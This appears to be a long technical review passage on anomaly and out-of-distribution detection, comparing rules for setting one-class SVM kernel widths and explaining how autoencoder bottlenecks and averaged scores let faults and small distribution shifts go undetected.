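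| Rule | Shuttle: s | Shuttle: F1 | Tennessee Eastman: s | Tennessee Eastman: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best width, found with labels | 17.0 | 0.96 | 12.25 | 0.18 |
| Trace | 13.1 | 0.96 | 11.2 | 0.18 |
| Modified mean | 17.2 | 0.96 | 11.4 | 0.18 |
| Edge detection | 14.1 | 0.95 | 14.1 | 0.18 |
| Coefficient of variation | 9.2 | 0.93 | 7.3 | 0.15 |
| Farthest neighbor | 225.0 | 0.91 | 24.1 | 0.17 |
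| Peak | 5.0 | 0.81 | 7.0 | 0.15 |

The Shuttle scores look better than they are because most of the test observations are normal, so a detector that accepted every observation would have an F1 of about 0.88. The farthest-neighbor rule, with its very large width, barely beats that, and the peak criterion does worse. On Tennessee Eastman, even the best width gives an F1 of 0.18, so choosing the width better would not solve the problem. If the detector accepted most normal readings at that width, about nine in ten of the readings it accepted were faulty.

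The peak criterion's poor result on Shuttle is odd, because Kakde and colleagues had found that it gave widths between 14 and 18 on the same data, close to the best width. On Tennessee Eastman it gave 16 to 21 in the earlier paper and 7 in the later one. The training samples, the grid of widths and the smoothing may all have differed, so anyone using the criterion should repeat it with several samples and grids.

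Other failures appear in two-dimensional data, where a plot shows whether the boundary is right. On refrigerant data with four clusters, the peak, trace and edge-detection rules separated all four, while the others merged two that lie close together. On a harder set with two rings and a disc, the farthest-neighbor and modified mean rules chose widths that were too large, and the coefficient of variation chose one so close to zero that the detector rejected every point on the test grid. Rules based on average distances are at a disadvantage with clusters because distances within a cluster differ so much from distances between clusters. In the mean criterion paper, Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested an older suggestion, setting √c to the median distance between inputs, which did badly on all five two-dimensional sets.

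In further simulations, the normal data filled a sphere in 5 to 40 dimensions, and the outliers lay in a surrounding shell half a radius thick. The trace, peak, farthest-neighbor and coefficient of variation rules kept F1 above 0.9, while the modified mean criterion got rapidly worse as the number of dimensions grew. Edge detection failed to find a width above 25 dimensions because it tries only widths a factor of ten apart, and the good widths fell between two of them.

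These outliers were less subtle than they sound, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shell is near its outer edge. If the points were spread evenly by volume, about 94% of them in 40 dimensions were more than 1.4 radii from the centre. The trace paper calls choosing a width without labels "an extremely difficult problem" and says its rule may fail on some kinds of data.

### Rules adapted from two-class problems

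Burnaev and colleagues supply the missing class artificially. They scatter points evenly over a region that includes the normal data, treat those points as anomalies, and choose the width that minimizes

(share of normal inputs flagged)/(1 − ν) + (share of artificial anomalies accepted)/ν.

Measuring the first share on the training inputs gives a biased answer because the detector was fitted to them. A second version therefore measures it on synthetic normal inputs, which SMOTE generates by interpolating between neighboring training inputs. Another rule, kernel polarization, requires no detector training and selects a width at which normal inputs resemble each other more than they resemble the artificial anomalies.

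They compared several rules on 96 data sets with between 5 and 1,909 variables. The version with synthetic normal inputs did slightly better than the one with training inputs. The coefficient of variation rule did worse than both, as did a rule that matches the fraction of support vectors to ν.

The anomalies in this test were also scattered evenly over a range twice as wide as that of the normal class, which favored rules that assume such anomalies. When the team simulated anomalies from a Gaussian distribution instead, the artificial points still led to a reasonable width. Typically a range of widths had almost the same error, and the team advises taking the largest. That is sensible for avoiding false alarms, but the smallest width in the range would be better for detecting subtle shifts.

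### Software defaults

Many users never apply any of these rules. In scikit-learn, a popular Python library, the default gamma is 1 divided by the number of variables times the variance of all the entries in the data table. If the user has first rescaled each variable to mean 0 and spread 1, then c equals the total variance, the sum of the variables' variances. That makes it easy to compare with the other formulas, here for 1,000 training inputs:

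| Rule | c as a multiple of the total variance |
|---|---|
| Mean criterion | 0.12 |
| Modified mean criterion | 0.27 |
| scikit-learn default | 1 |
| Variance rule | 2 |

The variance rule sets s² equal to the total variance. Liao and colleagues compared it with other criteria on satellite images of Botswana, training one SVDD for each of 14 land cover types and assigning each pixel to the best match. The modified mean and peak criteria both labelled 87.6% of pixels correctly, the variance rule 84.6% and the mean criterion 80.2%. A width between the extremes did best in this test, but the task was classification, so the result is only weak evidence about detecting novelties.

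Without rescaling, the scikit-learn default can make the kernel far too wide, because the variance of all the entries includes the differences between the variables' means. For two variables with spread 1 and means 0 and 100, it gives c ≈ 5,000, although the total variance is 2, and the detector's boundary is effectively a sphere. The default ν of 0.5 puts up to half of the training data outside the boundary, so a user who keeps it can expect false alarms on roughly half of all normal inputs.

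### How ν and c interact

At a fixed kernel width c, raising ν moves the boundary inwards and leaves more training inputs outside. Changing c can have a similar effect to changing ν. In Schölkopf and colleagues' toy figures, lowering ν from 0.5 to 0.1 made the boundary respond to a few extra points in one corner. Keeping ν at 0.5 and lowering c to 0.1 had the same effect for a different reason. At a shorter length scale, a few points near each other count as a group of their own.

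But ν can't make up for a badly chosen width. In the example with spreads of 10 and 1, a very wide kernel gives a circular boundary, and ν sets only its radius. To exclude a reading of 5 on the narrow axis, the radius would have to be below 5, and the detector would then reject about 62% of normal readings. When c is very small, ν has no effect, because every weight is 1/n for any ν below 1.

The toy figures show the start of this second problem, since the smaller c gave fewer outliers and more support vectors. The fraction of support vectors estimates the false alarm rate on new inputs, so a fraction far above ν suggests that the width is too small for the amount of data. This is a useful warning sign, but Burnaev and colleagues' poor results with the matching rule show that it can't identify a good width, because too many widths pass the test.

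### Contaminated training data

Training data often include a few unnoticed abnormal readings, and setting ν above zero is meant to leave them outside the boundary. If 50 of 1,000 training readings are faulty and ν is 0.01, at most 10 readings can be outside, so at least 40 faulty ones are inside or on the boundary.

Raising ν to 0.05 is usually enough for isolated errors but not for a repeated fault. Suppose the 50 faulty readings are identical and unlike anything normal, and the normal readings are nearly identical to each other. Without a cap on individual weights, training would split the total weight equally between the two groups, because that minimizes the sum of squares. The cap limits the faulty group's total to 0.05/ν, which is less than half only when ν is above 0.1. If ν is 0.1 or lower, the fault lies on the boundary, and the detector accepts every new occurrence of it.

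A narrower kernel makes this worse. It reduces the similarity of normal readings to each other, but identical faults keep a similarity of 1. If the weighted similarity within the normal group drops to 0.25, a fifth of the total weight on the fault is enough to balance the normal group, and ν must exceed 0.25 to exclude the fault. At that setting the detector would also reject about a fifth of the normal readings. It is much better to find and remove the repeated fault.

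Contamination can also distort the kernel width c. Among 1,000 readings with a variance of 1, a single false reading of 1,000 raises the variance to about 1,000 but hardly changes the median. Any rule that sets c in proportion to the variance therefore increases c by the same factor.

Liao and colleagues found extreme values of this kind in images of the Kennedy Space Center, where some saturated pixels had values above 65,500 although the normal range ended at 1,244. With these values included, average accuracy over five runs was between 46% and 50% for all four rules they tried. Individual runs ranged from 22% to 83%, presumably depending on which saturated pixels fell into the training sample. After they replaced the saturated values with zero, the modified mean criterion reached 85% and 84% in the first two runs, up from 49% and 33%. The peak criterion also improved in those runs even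 though it doesn't use variances, so the saturated values must have done harm in other ways than through the variances.

### Other kernels

The Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖/c), falls off more sharply near zero distance than the Gaussian and so responds more to small differences, but its width c must still be chosen. A one-class SVM looks for a region that is small in feature space, so, as Schölkopf and colleagues point out, which regions count as small depends on the kernel. If the kernel hardly changes along some direction of the input space, a region can extend a long way in that direction and still count as small.

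## How an autoencoder scores inputs and how its bottleneck shapes what it misses

An autoencoder learns what to pass through its narrow middle layer, the bottleneck. What it has learned, rather than a kernel, determines which differences between inputs raise its score.

The network has two halves. The encoder g turns an input x, a list of n numbers, into a shorter list z = g(x) of d numbers, which is the content of the bottleneck. The decoder h turns z back into n numbers, the reconstruction x̂ = h(z). An image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels might pass through the bottleneck as just two numbers. The reconstruction error is usually the mean squared difference between the two:

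error(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)².

Training minimizes the average of this same error over the normal data. It starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the error on one batch of inputs at a time.

The score is useful only if the network reconstructs unfamiliar inputs worse than normal ones. Training lowers the error on normal data but does not directly raise it on unfamiliar inputs, because the loss includes only normal data. The bottleneck is supposed to raise it indirectly. Because the network must compress each input into a few numbers, it has to rely on regularities in the normal data, and it should poorly reconstruct an input that breaks them.

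An input has zero reconstruction error only if the autoencoder returns it unchanged, so any input with zero error must belong to the learned range, the set of all outputs the autoencoder can produce. Which out-of-distribution inputs the autoencoder misses therefore depends largely on what its learned range contains besides normal data.

### The linear case

The range is easiest to work out when the encoder and decoder are both linear, meaning they only multiply their inputs by weights and add the results. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) builds on results from the late 1980s to prove that such a network can perfectly reconstruct inputs at any distance from the training data.

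If the data have mean zero and each input x is a row vector, the reconstruction is x̂ = xW₁W₂, where W₁ holds the encoder's weights and W₂ the decoder's. Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that the best such network keeps the leading principal components, the directions in which the training data vary most. If the columns of V are the first d of these directions, each of length 1, then W₁ = VC and W₂ = C⁻¹Vᵀ for some invertible matrix C. The matrix C cancels, so x̂ = xVVᵀ, the perpendicular projection of x onto the subspace that the d directions span. The error is therefore the squared distance from x to that subspace, divided by n.

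Now take any input inside the subspace, a = cVᵀ, where c is a list of d numbers. Because VᵀV is the identity matrix,

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a,

and the error is zero however large c is. To get far from all the training data at once, start from a point on the outer edge of the data within the subspace and keep moving outwards. If the data don't have mean zero, constant terms in the two layers subtract the mean and add it back, and the argument is the same.

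For example, suppose that every normal input has two equal measurements, so the data lie on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 1). A linear autoencoder with a one-number bottleneck learns this line. It reconstructs (100, 100) perfectly, even if no training value was above 2. It reconstructs (1, 2) as (1.5, 1.5), with a mean squared error of 0.25, so the detector scores a small difference between the measurements as more anomalous than a large increase in both.

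This can be a strength. In the earlier example of two thermometers in one tank, the readings have a spread of 10 along their shared direction and 1 across it. A one-class SVM with a very wide kernel draws a circle of radius 20 around them. A linear autoencoder with a one-number bottleneck keeps the shared direction and puts the difference between the thermometers into the error. With thresholds that flag about 5% of normal readings, the two detectors have opposite weaknesses:

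| Change in the tank | Flagged by the circle | Flagged by the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| One thermometer reads 5 degrees too high | 6% | 94% |
| Both thermometers read 50 degrees too high | 100% | 5% |

The autoencoder detects a drifting sensor very well but cannot detect an overheating tank. Even a subtle shift can clearly raise the reconstruction error if it breaks a tight relation between measurements, but a shift that preserves the relation does not raise the error, however large it is.

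### Extrapolation and interpolation in nonlinear networks

Practical autoencoders apply a nonlinear activation function between layers, most commonly the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Bouman and Heskes point out that a small ReLU network can fail on the diagonal data exactly as a linear one does. Suppose the encoder computes z = max(0, (x₁ + x₂)/2) and the decoder outputs (z, z). If the normal values are positive, every normal input has zero error, and so does (100, 100). The ReLU helps only on the negative side of the diagonal, where (−100, −100) is reconstructed as (0, 0) with an error of 10,000.

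Larger ReLU networks are made of linear pieces. Each unit switches on or off at some boundary in input space, and training places most of these boundaries where the data are. Bouman and Heskes suggest that no more units switch beyond the edge of the data, so the network acts there as one fixed linear map and can reconstruct inputs far from the data along some direction.

They tested this on small two-dimensional data sets with 100 points per cluster or curve. Most of the networks had layers of 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units. With one Gaussian cluster, a ReLU network reconstructed a region well outside the training data almost perfectly, with error below 0.1. The error there was lower than in much of the area the normal data occupied. The regions were even larger for points scattered around a parabola, including in a deeper network with up to 100 units in a layer.

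With two clusters, a ReLU network also reconstructed some of the empty space between them. This can hide faults, as in the earlier example of the valve whose normal positions are 0 and 1. If two sensors both report the position, the normal readings are (0, 0) and (1, 1). A linear autoencoder with a one-number bottleneck learns the line through these points. A valve jammed at 0.5 gives the reading (0.5, 0.5), which is on that line and so has zero reconstruction error.

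Sigmoid activations reduce the problem of extrapolation. A sigmoid unit's output stays between 0 and 1, so a final linear layer can produce only a bounded set of outputs, and any input far enough from that set must have a large error. In the test with one cluster, the sigmoid network's low-error region ended near the first and last data points. With two clusters, however, a strip between them had a lower error than many of the normal points. Sigmoids are also hard to use in deep networks, because the training signal shrinks as it passes back through each layer.

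### The digit experiments

Bouman and Heskes then trained a convolutional autoencoder, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, on the MNIST handwritten digits. The bottleneck held two numbers, so they could plot it as a two-dimensional map. They decoded each point on the map into an image, ran that image through the autoencoder and recorded the reconstruction error.

With the digits 4, 5 and 7 as normal data, the map had a low-error area away from the training digits. The point (−4.2, −5.2) decodes to an image that shares some strokes with the normal digits but doesn't look like any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal digit was 8.47. With 0 and 1 as normal data, a point where the two classes meet on the map decoded to a blend of the two digits. The blend had an error of 0.022, against a minimum of 1.61 for normal digits. (The pixels run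 from 0 to 1, so a true mean could not exceed 1. These figures are presumably sums over the image.)

No threshold could catch these two images without also flagging every normal digit. Much of the contrast comes from how the images were made. A real digit's error is never close to zero because two numbers can't record its quirks of handwriting, which an image produced by the decoder doesn't have. Bouman and Heskes also searched the map for the lowest errors, whereas inputs from a camera or sensor aren't selected that way. The experiment proves that such blind spots exist, but it doesn't show how often real OOD inputs fall into them.

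The failure was also unpredictable. How easy the low-error regions were to find depended on the random seed and on which digits counted as normal, and some regions disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. One region at the edge of the 1s was harmless because it decoded to a 1 drawn at an unusual slant, which a good detector should accept. Bouman and Heskes worry more about the unpredictability than about any single image, because a user with only normal data can't tell whether a given network will fail. They recommend searching a trained autoencoder for abnormal inputs with low reconstruction error before relying on it, using gradient descent when the bottleneck is too large to map.

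In a later experiment on real digits, described in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the autoencoder for 4, 5 and 7 and tested it on the other seven digits, where its AUROC was 0.866. A detector with severe blind spots can therefore still rank most unfamiliar digits correctly, which is one reason the blind spots are easy to overlook.

### Too wide and too narrow a range

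Yamaç and colleagues also explain how an autoencoder's range can be too large or too small. They suppose that the normal data consist of several types, and approximate each type near a given point by a flat subspace. The learned range should be the union of the types, which is the set of points that belong to at least one of them. The join is the smallest flat subspace that contains all the types, so it also contains every mixture of them. The meet contains only what all the types have in common.

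Suppose a plant runs pump A or pump B, but never both, and records the flow through A, the flow through B and the size of any leak. Normal readings look like (4, 0, 0) or (0, 4, 0). The union is two lines, the join is the plane through them, and the meet is the point (0, 0, 0). The distances from three readings to these sets are as follows.

| Reading | To the join | To the union | To the meet |
|---|---|---|---|
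| (4, 0, 0), pump A alone | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| (3, 4, 0), both pumps running | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| (4, 0, 2), pump A with a leak | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |

If the learned range is the join, the detector catches the leak but assigns zero reconstruction error when both pumps run at once. If the range is the meet, even normal readings have large errors, and a normal flow of 6 gets a higher anomaly score than either fault. Only the union separates both faults from normal operation. Yamaç and colleagues prove that no range containing all the normal data puts any input further away than the union does.

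A linear autoencoder can't learn the union here. The range of a linear map is always a flat subspace, so if it contains both lines, it also contains the plane through them. A nonlinear network can do better, as a toy experiment with two normal types and anomalies in the plane between them illustrates:

| Network | Mean error, normal | Mean error, anomalies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, bottleneck of 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.456 |
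| ReLU, bottleneck of 2 | 0.24 | 1.62 | 1.000 |
| Linear, bottleneck of 1 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 0.422 |

The two networks with a bottleneck of 2 have opposite results, so the bottleneck's width alone isn't enough to predict what a detector will miss. Nonlinearity makes the union possible but doesn't guarantee it. The reconstruction loss never penalizes a range for being too large, so Yamaç and colleagues add a "push-pull" term to the training.

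A linear autoencoder with a narrow bottleneck discards the directions that contribute least to the total variation in the data. Suppose a plant makes ten products equally often. All ten vary along one shared direction with variance 1, and each also varies along its own direction with variance 5. In the pooled data, each product's own direction has a variance of 5/10 = 0.5, because the other nine products don't vary along it. A linear autoencoder with a one-number bottleneck therefore keeps the shared direction, and each product's variation along its own direction goes into the reconstruction error, even though it is the larger variation within that product. Yamaç and colleagues prove the general result for types of input that have the same mean and whose own directions are at right angles.

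This geometric account has two limits. First, the error equals the distance to the range only if the network sends each input to the nearest point in the range, which real networks needn't do. The error can be larger than that distance but never smaller, so an input inside the range may still be flagged if the encoder misplaces it. Second, a flat subspace extends indefinitely, so a network can reconstruct inputs far from the data even when its range is no wider than the union of subspaces. Yamaç and colleagues also attribute this extrapolation to too wide a range, but on the diagonal data, (100, 100) lies in the union itself, and even their ideal network would reconstruct it perfectly. To exclude that point, the range would have to end where the data do.

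In their digit experiments, widening the bottleneck from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC for 4, 5 and 7 from 0.866 to 0.893, so two was too few. At a width of nine, the AUROC still depended heavily on which digits were normal. It was 0.910 when the normal digits were 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8, but 0.704 when they were 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9. In the harder case, 1 was an unfamiliar digit, and Yamaç and colleagues argue that networks reconstruct it well because it lies among mixtures of the normal digits. Another, simpler reason may be that a 1 has few bright pixels, so even a poor copy of it has a small total error.

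### The identity shortcut

Another possible explanation for missed anomalies is that an autoencoder might learn to copy every input. This "identity shortcut" would minimize the training loss but detect nothing. You et al. (2022) proposed this explanation for reconstruction methods, and other researchers adopted it.

Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, reply that a small enough bottleneck rules out the shortcut of copying every input. They consider a bottleneck of d numbers between two layers of D numbers and treat the connections as linear. To copy every input, the two weight matrices must multiply to the D × D identity matrix. This gives D² equations in 2Dd weights, so they conclude that no solution exists when d is less than D/2. Comparing ranks gives a stronger bound. The product of the two matrices has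 rank at most d, and the identity matrix has rank D, so an exact copy of every vector is impossible for any d below D.

With D = 1,024, their networks' error on chest X-rays fell as the bottleneck widened, but stopped falling at about 512 numbers. Even beyond that point, abnormal images had larger errors than normal ones, so the networks had not learned to copy everything.

Bouman and Heskes chose a bottleneck of two numbers for their digit experiments partly to test this explanation. A network with such a narrow bottleneck can't copy every input, yet theirs still reconstructed images that it should have rejected. This is consistent with the proof, because such a network can still copy some of the wrong inputs. In the diagonal example, a single number is enough to reproduce (100, 100).

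Cai and colleagues also saw narrow networks reconstruct abnormal regions. They propose that the bottleneck should carry exactly as much information as the normal data contain, and none about abnormalities. This goal is reasonable, but they control the information only by changing d. That limits how many numbers pass through the bottleneck, but not what those numbers can represent.

Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, removed the bottleneck by making the middle layer at least as large as the input, adding skip connections (which carry the output of encoder layers directly to the decoder), or doing both. On two-dimensional toy data, none of these networks learned to copy every input. Yong and Brintrup suggest that the nonlinear layers and the training procedure make the identity function hard to learn, though they have no proof that a network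 never learns it.

On real data, removing the bottleneck sometimes helped. They trained ordinary autoencoders on CIFAR photographs and tested them on SVHN, a collection of house numbers, and then did the same with images of clothing and MNIST digits:

| Network | Photographs vs. house numbers: AUROC | Clothing vs. digits: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 0.686 | 0.986 |
| Large middle layer | 0.692 | 0.976 |
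| Bottleneck with skip connections | 0.816 | 0.912 |
| Large middle layer with skip connections | 0.820 | 0.858 |

On the photographs, the best results across all the variants, including averages over several networks, were 0.696 with a bottleneck and 0.849 without one. On the clothing, the best network with a bottleneck scored 0.992, compared with 0.990 for the best without one.

The comparison is weaker evidence about width than its title suggests. The image networks had a layer of 100 units just before the middle layer, so even those with a "large" middle layer reduced each image to 100 numbers unless skip connections bypassed the 100-unit layer. That probably explains why enlarging the middle layer changed so little. Even the bottlenecked networks weren't narrow, since their middle layers were at least a tenth the size of the input, or about 307 numbers for a CIFAR photograph. House numbers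 also differ greatly from photographs of animals and vehicles, so the test doesn't show how these networks would handle subtle shifts.

### Experiments that vary the width

The clearest evidence that width matters comes from particle physics, where conservation laws determine how many numbers it takes to describe the normal data. Ngairangbam, Rozwoda and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on simulated decays of the top quark. A normal top quark decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, which then decays into two lighter quarks. The anomalies were top quarks that decayed into the same three particles in a single step. Each input was the nine momentum components of the three particles. In the ideal case, it takes four numbers to describe a normal decay and five to describe an anomalous one.

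They ran the test on the exact momenta of the quarks and again on momenta inferred from jets, the sprays of particles that quarks turn into. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

| Bottleneck | Exact momenta: normal error | Exact momenta: AUROC | From jets: normal error | From jets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0329 | 0.845 | 0.0589 | 0.694 |
| 4 | 0.0026 | 0.942 | 0.0172 | 0.725 |
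| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.870 | 0.0019 | 0.549 |

A bottleneck of three numbers is too small to describe the normal decays, so their reconstruction errors are high. A bottleneck of five describes them about nine times more accurately than one of four, by this measure, but it can also describe the anomalies. In the more realistic test on jets, the network with the most accurate reconstructions was barely better than guessing at detecting anomalies.

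Choosing the bottleneck width therefore has the same problem as choosing a kernel width by cross-validation. Held-out normal data can show that a bottleneck is too narrow but not that it is too wide. In the jet test, the network with the lowest error on normal data was the worst detector.

Dillon, Harkin and Javed (2025), in *Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics*, saw a similar pattern on simulated collisions described by 19 numbers. As they widened the bottleneck from 4 to 8 and then 12 numbers, the ordinary autoencoder's error on normal collisions fell, while its detection of hypothetical new particles generally got worse and more variable.

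A bottleneck width that suits one kind of image can work poorly for another. Cai and colleagues tried widths from 1 to 128 on four sets of medical images and found that the best width was 4 for both sets of chest X-rays but 32 and 16 for the two sets of brain scans. On one set of X-rays, AUROC fell from 0.729 at a width of 4 to 0.605 at 128. On one set of brain scans, it rose from 0.708 at a width of 4 to 0.871 at 32. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they found the best widths by testing on abnormal images, which a user with only normal data couldn't do.

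Other experiments have found little effect. Zeleny and Gawron (2026), in *Spectrogram-Based CNN Autoencoder for One-Class Anomaly Detection in Machining Vibration Signals*, looked for chatter, a harmful vibration, in recordings from a lathe. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, resembles AUROC but depends more on the share of alarms that are genuine. Their PR-AUC scores were 0.85, 0.82, 0.86 and 0.85 for bottlenecks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 numbers. The results varied by about 0.12 between parts of the data, which could have hidden a modest effect, but there was no sign of a sharp peak like the one in the top quark data. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), another particle physics paper, settled on a six-number bottleneck and found that performance depended little on the number of layers or units per layer.

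A wide bottleneck doesn't hurt detection if the extra units can't carry unfamiliar values. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) describes an autoencoder that clips values outside the ranges it has learned. On three data sets, its AUROC levelled off as the bottleneck grew from 5 units to 300. The reconstruction error on normal data kept falling, while the error on outliers stayed high.

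This design still depends on clean training data. Across seven small data sets, its average AUROC was 0.833 when the training data contained no anomalies, 0.751 when they made up 5% and 0.720 when they made up 20%. More than two thirds of the drop came from the first 5%. An ordinary autoencoder has no equivalent of the one-class SVM's ν and learns to reconstruct whatever it trains on, including anomalies.

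### When the bottleneck has the wrong shape

A bottleneck can hold the right number of values and still fail on some normal inputs. For example, a sensor might report the angle of a rotating shaft as a point on a circle. One number is enough to specify the angle, but a circle can't be flattened onto a line without cutting it somewhere. An autoencoder with a one-number bottleneck must therefore reconstruct angles near the cut badly, and tends to raise false alarms every time the shaft passes them.

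Ngairangbam and colleagues showed the same effect on a sphere, whose surface is two-dimensional but has no continuous flat map. They trained a network with a two-number bottleneck on 400,000 points from the surface. It reconstructed most points well, but its errors peaked around one spot. A three-number bottleneck removed the peak but could also let the network reconstruct points off the surface.

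Their solution was to give the bottleneck the same shape as the data. For data on a sphere, they used a bottleneck of three numbers, rescaled so that the point they define always lies on a sphere. The idealized top quark data have the shape of two spheres combined, and a bottleneck built to match raised AUROC from 0.942 to 0.947 on the exact momenta and from 0.725 to 0.732 on the jets. These gains are small compared with the effect of choosing the wrong width. They also depend on knowing the shape in advance, which is rare outside physics.

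### Errors that disappear in the average

Averaging the error over the whole input can hide an anomaly even when the network reconstructs it badly. Zeleny and Gawron's main data set comes from a broaching machine, which cuts gear teeth by driving a toothed tool through a workpiece. They turned the vibrations of each stroke into an image of frequency against time and trained an autoencoder with a 16-number bottleneck on 5,000 normal strokes. When they scored each test stroke by the mean squared error over its whole image, the detector raised no false alarms but missed half of the anomalous strokes.

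Chatter often lasts only a small part of a stroke. Zeleny and Gawron therefore divided each image into strips along the time axis, averaged the absolute error within each strip, and used the highest average as the score. If the error doubles in one of seven equal strips, the average over the whole image rises by only 14%, but the highest strip average doubles. PR-AUC rose from 0.593 to 0.979 with seven strips. With five, it was 0.945, and the detector caught 91% of the anomalous strokes.

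Averaging can't be the whole explanation, though. Zeleny and Gawron also tested principal component analysis, which amounts to a linear autoencoder, with up to 32 components. It reached a PR-AUC of 0.982 using the same whole-image mean squared error that failed with the convolutional network. The convolutional network must therefore have been reconstructing the normal strokes too badly, the anomalous ones too well, or both. But on the lathe recordings, the convolutional network scored 0.788 with the whole-image error and 0.775 with the strips, ahead of a one-class SVM at 0.754 and principal component analysis at 0.724. These differences were small compared with the variation from one part of the data to another.

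## Why a small shift stays below the alarm threshold

A detector can miss a small shift because the shifted inputs fall where normal inputs also fall, because the shift runs along a direction the detector ignores, or because the detector adds one shifted measurement to so many ordinary ones that their noise hides it. No detector that judges inputs one at a time can reliably separate shifted inputs from normal ones where they overlap, but a different choice of features or score can help with the other two problems.

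### Overlap

Suppose normal readings are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fault adds a fixed amount to them. Even an engineer who knew that amount could do no better than flag readings above a threshold. At a false alarm rate of 1%, that threshold is 2.33, and the test catches 9% of faulty readings if the fault adds 1, 37% if it adds 2, and 75% if it adds 3.

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. If normal and OOD inputs are equally common, the best possible test is right ½(1 + TV) of the time, a formula that *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) applies to a detector's scores. For a fault that adds 1, TV is 0.38, so the best test is right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative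 Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that no detector can be perfect if the distributions overlap, even one that knows the normal distribution exactly.

A shift can even lower the alarm rate if it only changes how often familiar inputs occur. In the earlier example of a plant that runs either pump A or pump B, suppose each runs half the time until A breaks down and B runs all the time. Every reading is still normal. If the detector falsely flags 1.5% of A's readings and 0.5% of B's, its alarm rate drops from 1% to 0.5% after the breakdown.

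*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes researchers accidentally designating as OOD a class of documents that was also in the training data. The detector correctly scored that class as very normal, so its AUROC was 0.326, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the researchers left the class out of training, AUROC rose to 0.911. If each input in a shifted set looks normal, a monitor has to look at many inputs together to notice the shift.

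### Direction

A shift can take inputs well outside the normal range without triggering an alarm. A linear autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't change when an input moves within the learned subspace. A one-class SVM with a very wide kernel has a spherical boundary, so inputs can move far in directions where the normal data vary little and still stay inside it.

Suppose the part of a shift perpendicular to the autoencoder's subspace falls on a single residual with standard deviation 1, and the detector flags the 1% of normal residuals with the largest absolute values. If a shift of size 5 is perpendicular to the subspace, the detector catches 99% of shifted inputs. If the same shift is at 30° to the subspace, it moves the residual by only 2.5, and the detector catches 47%. At 10°, the detector catches 4%.

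A change in load or lighting tends to move inputs along directions in which they already vary. An autoencoder learns to reproduce those directions, so the shift adds little to the reconstruction error. Shifts in random directions, by contrast, would rarely be a problem. A linear autoencoder that keeps 32 directions of a 784-pixel image leaves, on average, 96% of a random shift's squared length in the residual. Ignoring a direction may not matter, depending on the anomalies. Yamaç and colleagues point out that a learned range can be larger than necessary without any loss, provided the extra room doesn't bring it closer to the anomalies.

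Distances between a neural network's features have the same weakness. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studies classifiers trained on a single domain, whose features respond mostly to differences between the classes. A shift at right angles to the directions the network has learned leaves the features almost unchanged. The paper also bounds how well a nearest-neighbor score can separate normal from OOD inputs. If the two groups are similar along the class directions and vary little outside them, their score distributions must be nearly the same.

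### Dilution

The squared reconstruction error is the sum of the squared errors in all coordinates. For example, an autoencoder's residuals on normal data might be 100 independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and variance 1, and a fault might shift one of them by 2 standard deviations.

For normal inputs, the sum of squares has a chi-squared distribution with 100 degrees of freedom, so its mean is 100 and its standard deviation is √200 ≈ 14.1. The fault raises the expected square of one residual from 1 to 1 + 2² = 5, so the mean of the sum rises by 4, or about 0.28 standard deviations. A false alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold of 135.8. For faulty inputs, the sum has a noncentral chi-squared distribution with noncentrality 2² = 4, and it exceeds the threshold 2.2% of the time, compared with 1% for normal inputs. Using the mean squared error instead of the sum doesn't change these rates,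 because the threshold is also divided by 100.

A two-sided test of the shifted residual alone flags values beyond ±2.58 and catches 28% of faulty inputs. If faulty and normal inputs were equally common, the best possible test of that residual would classify 84% of inputs correctly, but the best test of the sum of squared residuals would classify only 55% correctly. So the detector loses most of the information about the fault when it adds up the squares.

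The same calculation gives the share of shifted inputs caught for other cases, always with one shifted coordinate and a false alarm rate of 1%:

| Coordinates in the sum | Shift of 2 | Shift of 3 | Shift of 4 | Shift of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 66% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 26% | 58% | 98% |
| 100 | 2.2% | 4.8% | 11% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 6.5% |

With 1,000 coordinates, even a shift of 6 standard deviations in one of them usually goes undetected. This estimate assumes that residuals are independent and equally variable, which real ones rarely are. Correlation reduces the effective number of coordinates, which can change the estimate a lot, and a few very noisy coordinates can hide shifts in the rest.

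A Gaussian kernel has the same problem because the squared distance inside it is also a sum over coordinates. If the normal data are p independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1, the average similarity of an input x to a very large training set is

(c/(c + 2))^(p/2) exp(−‖x‖²/(c + 2)).

This is the one-class SVM's score at ν = 1. It depends on x only through the sum of squares ‖x‖², so the table also applies to this detector at any kernel width.

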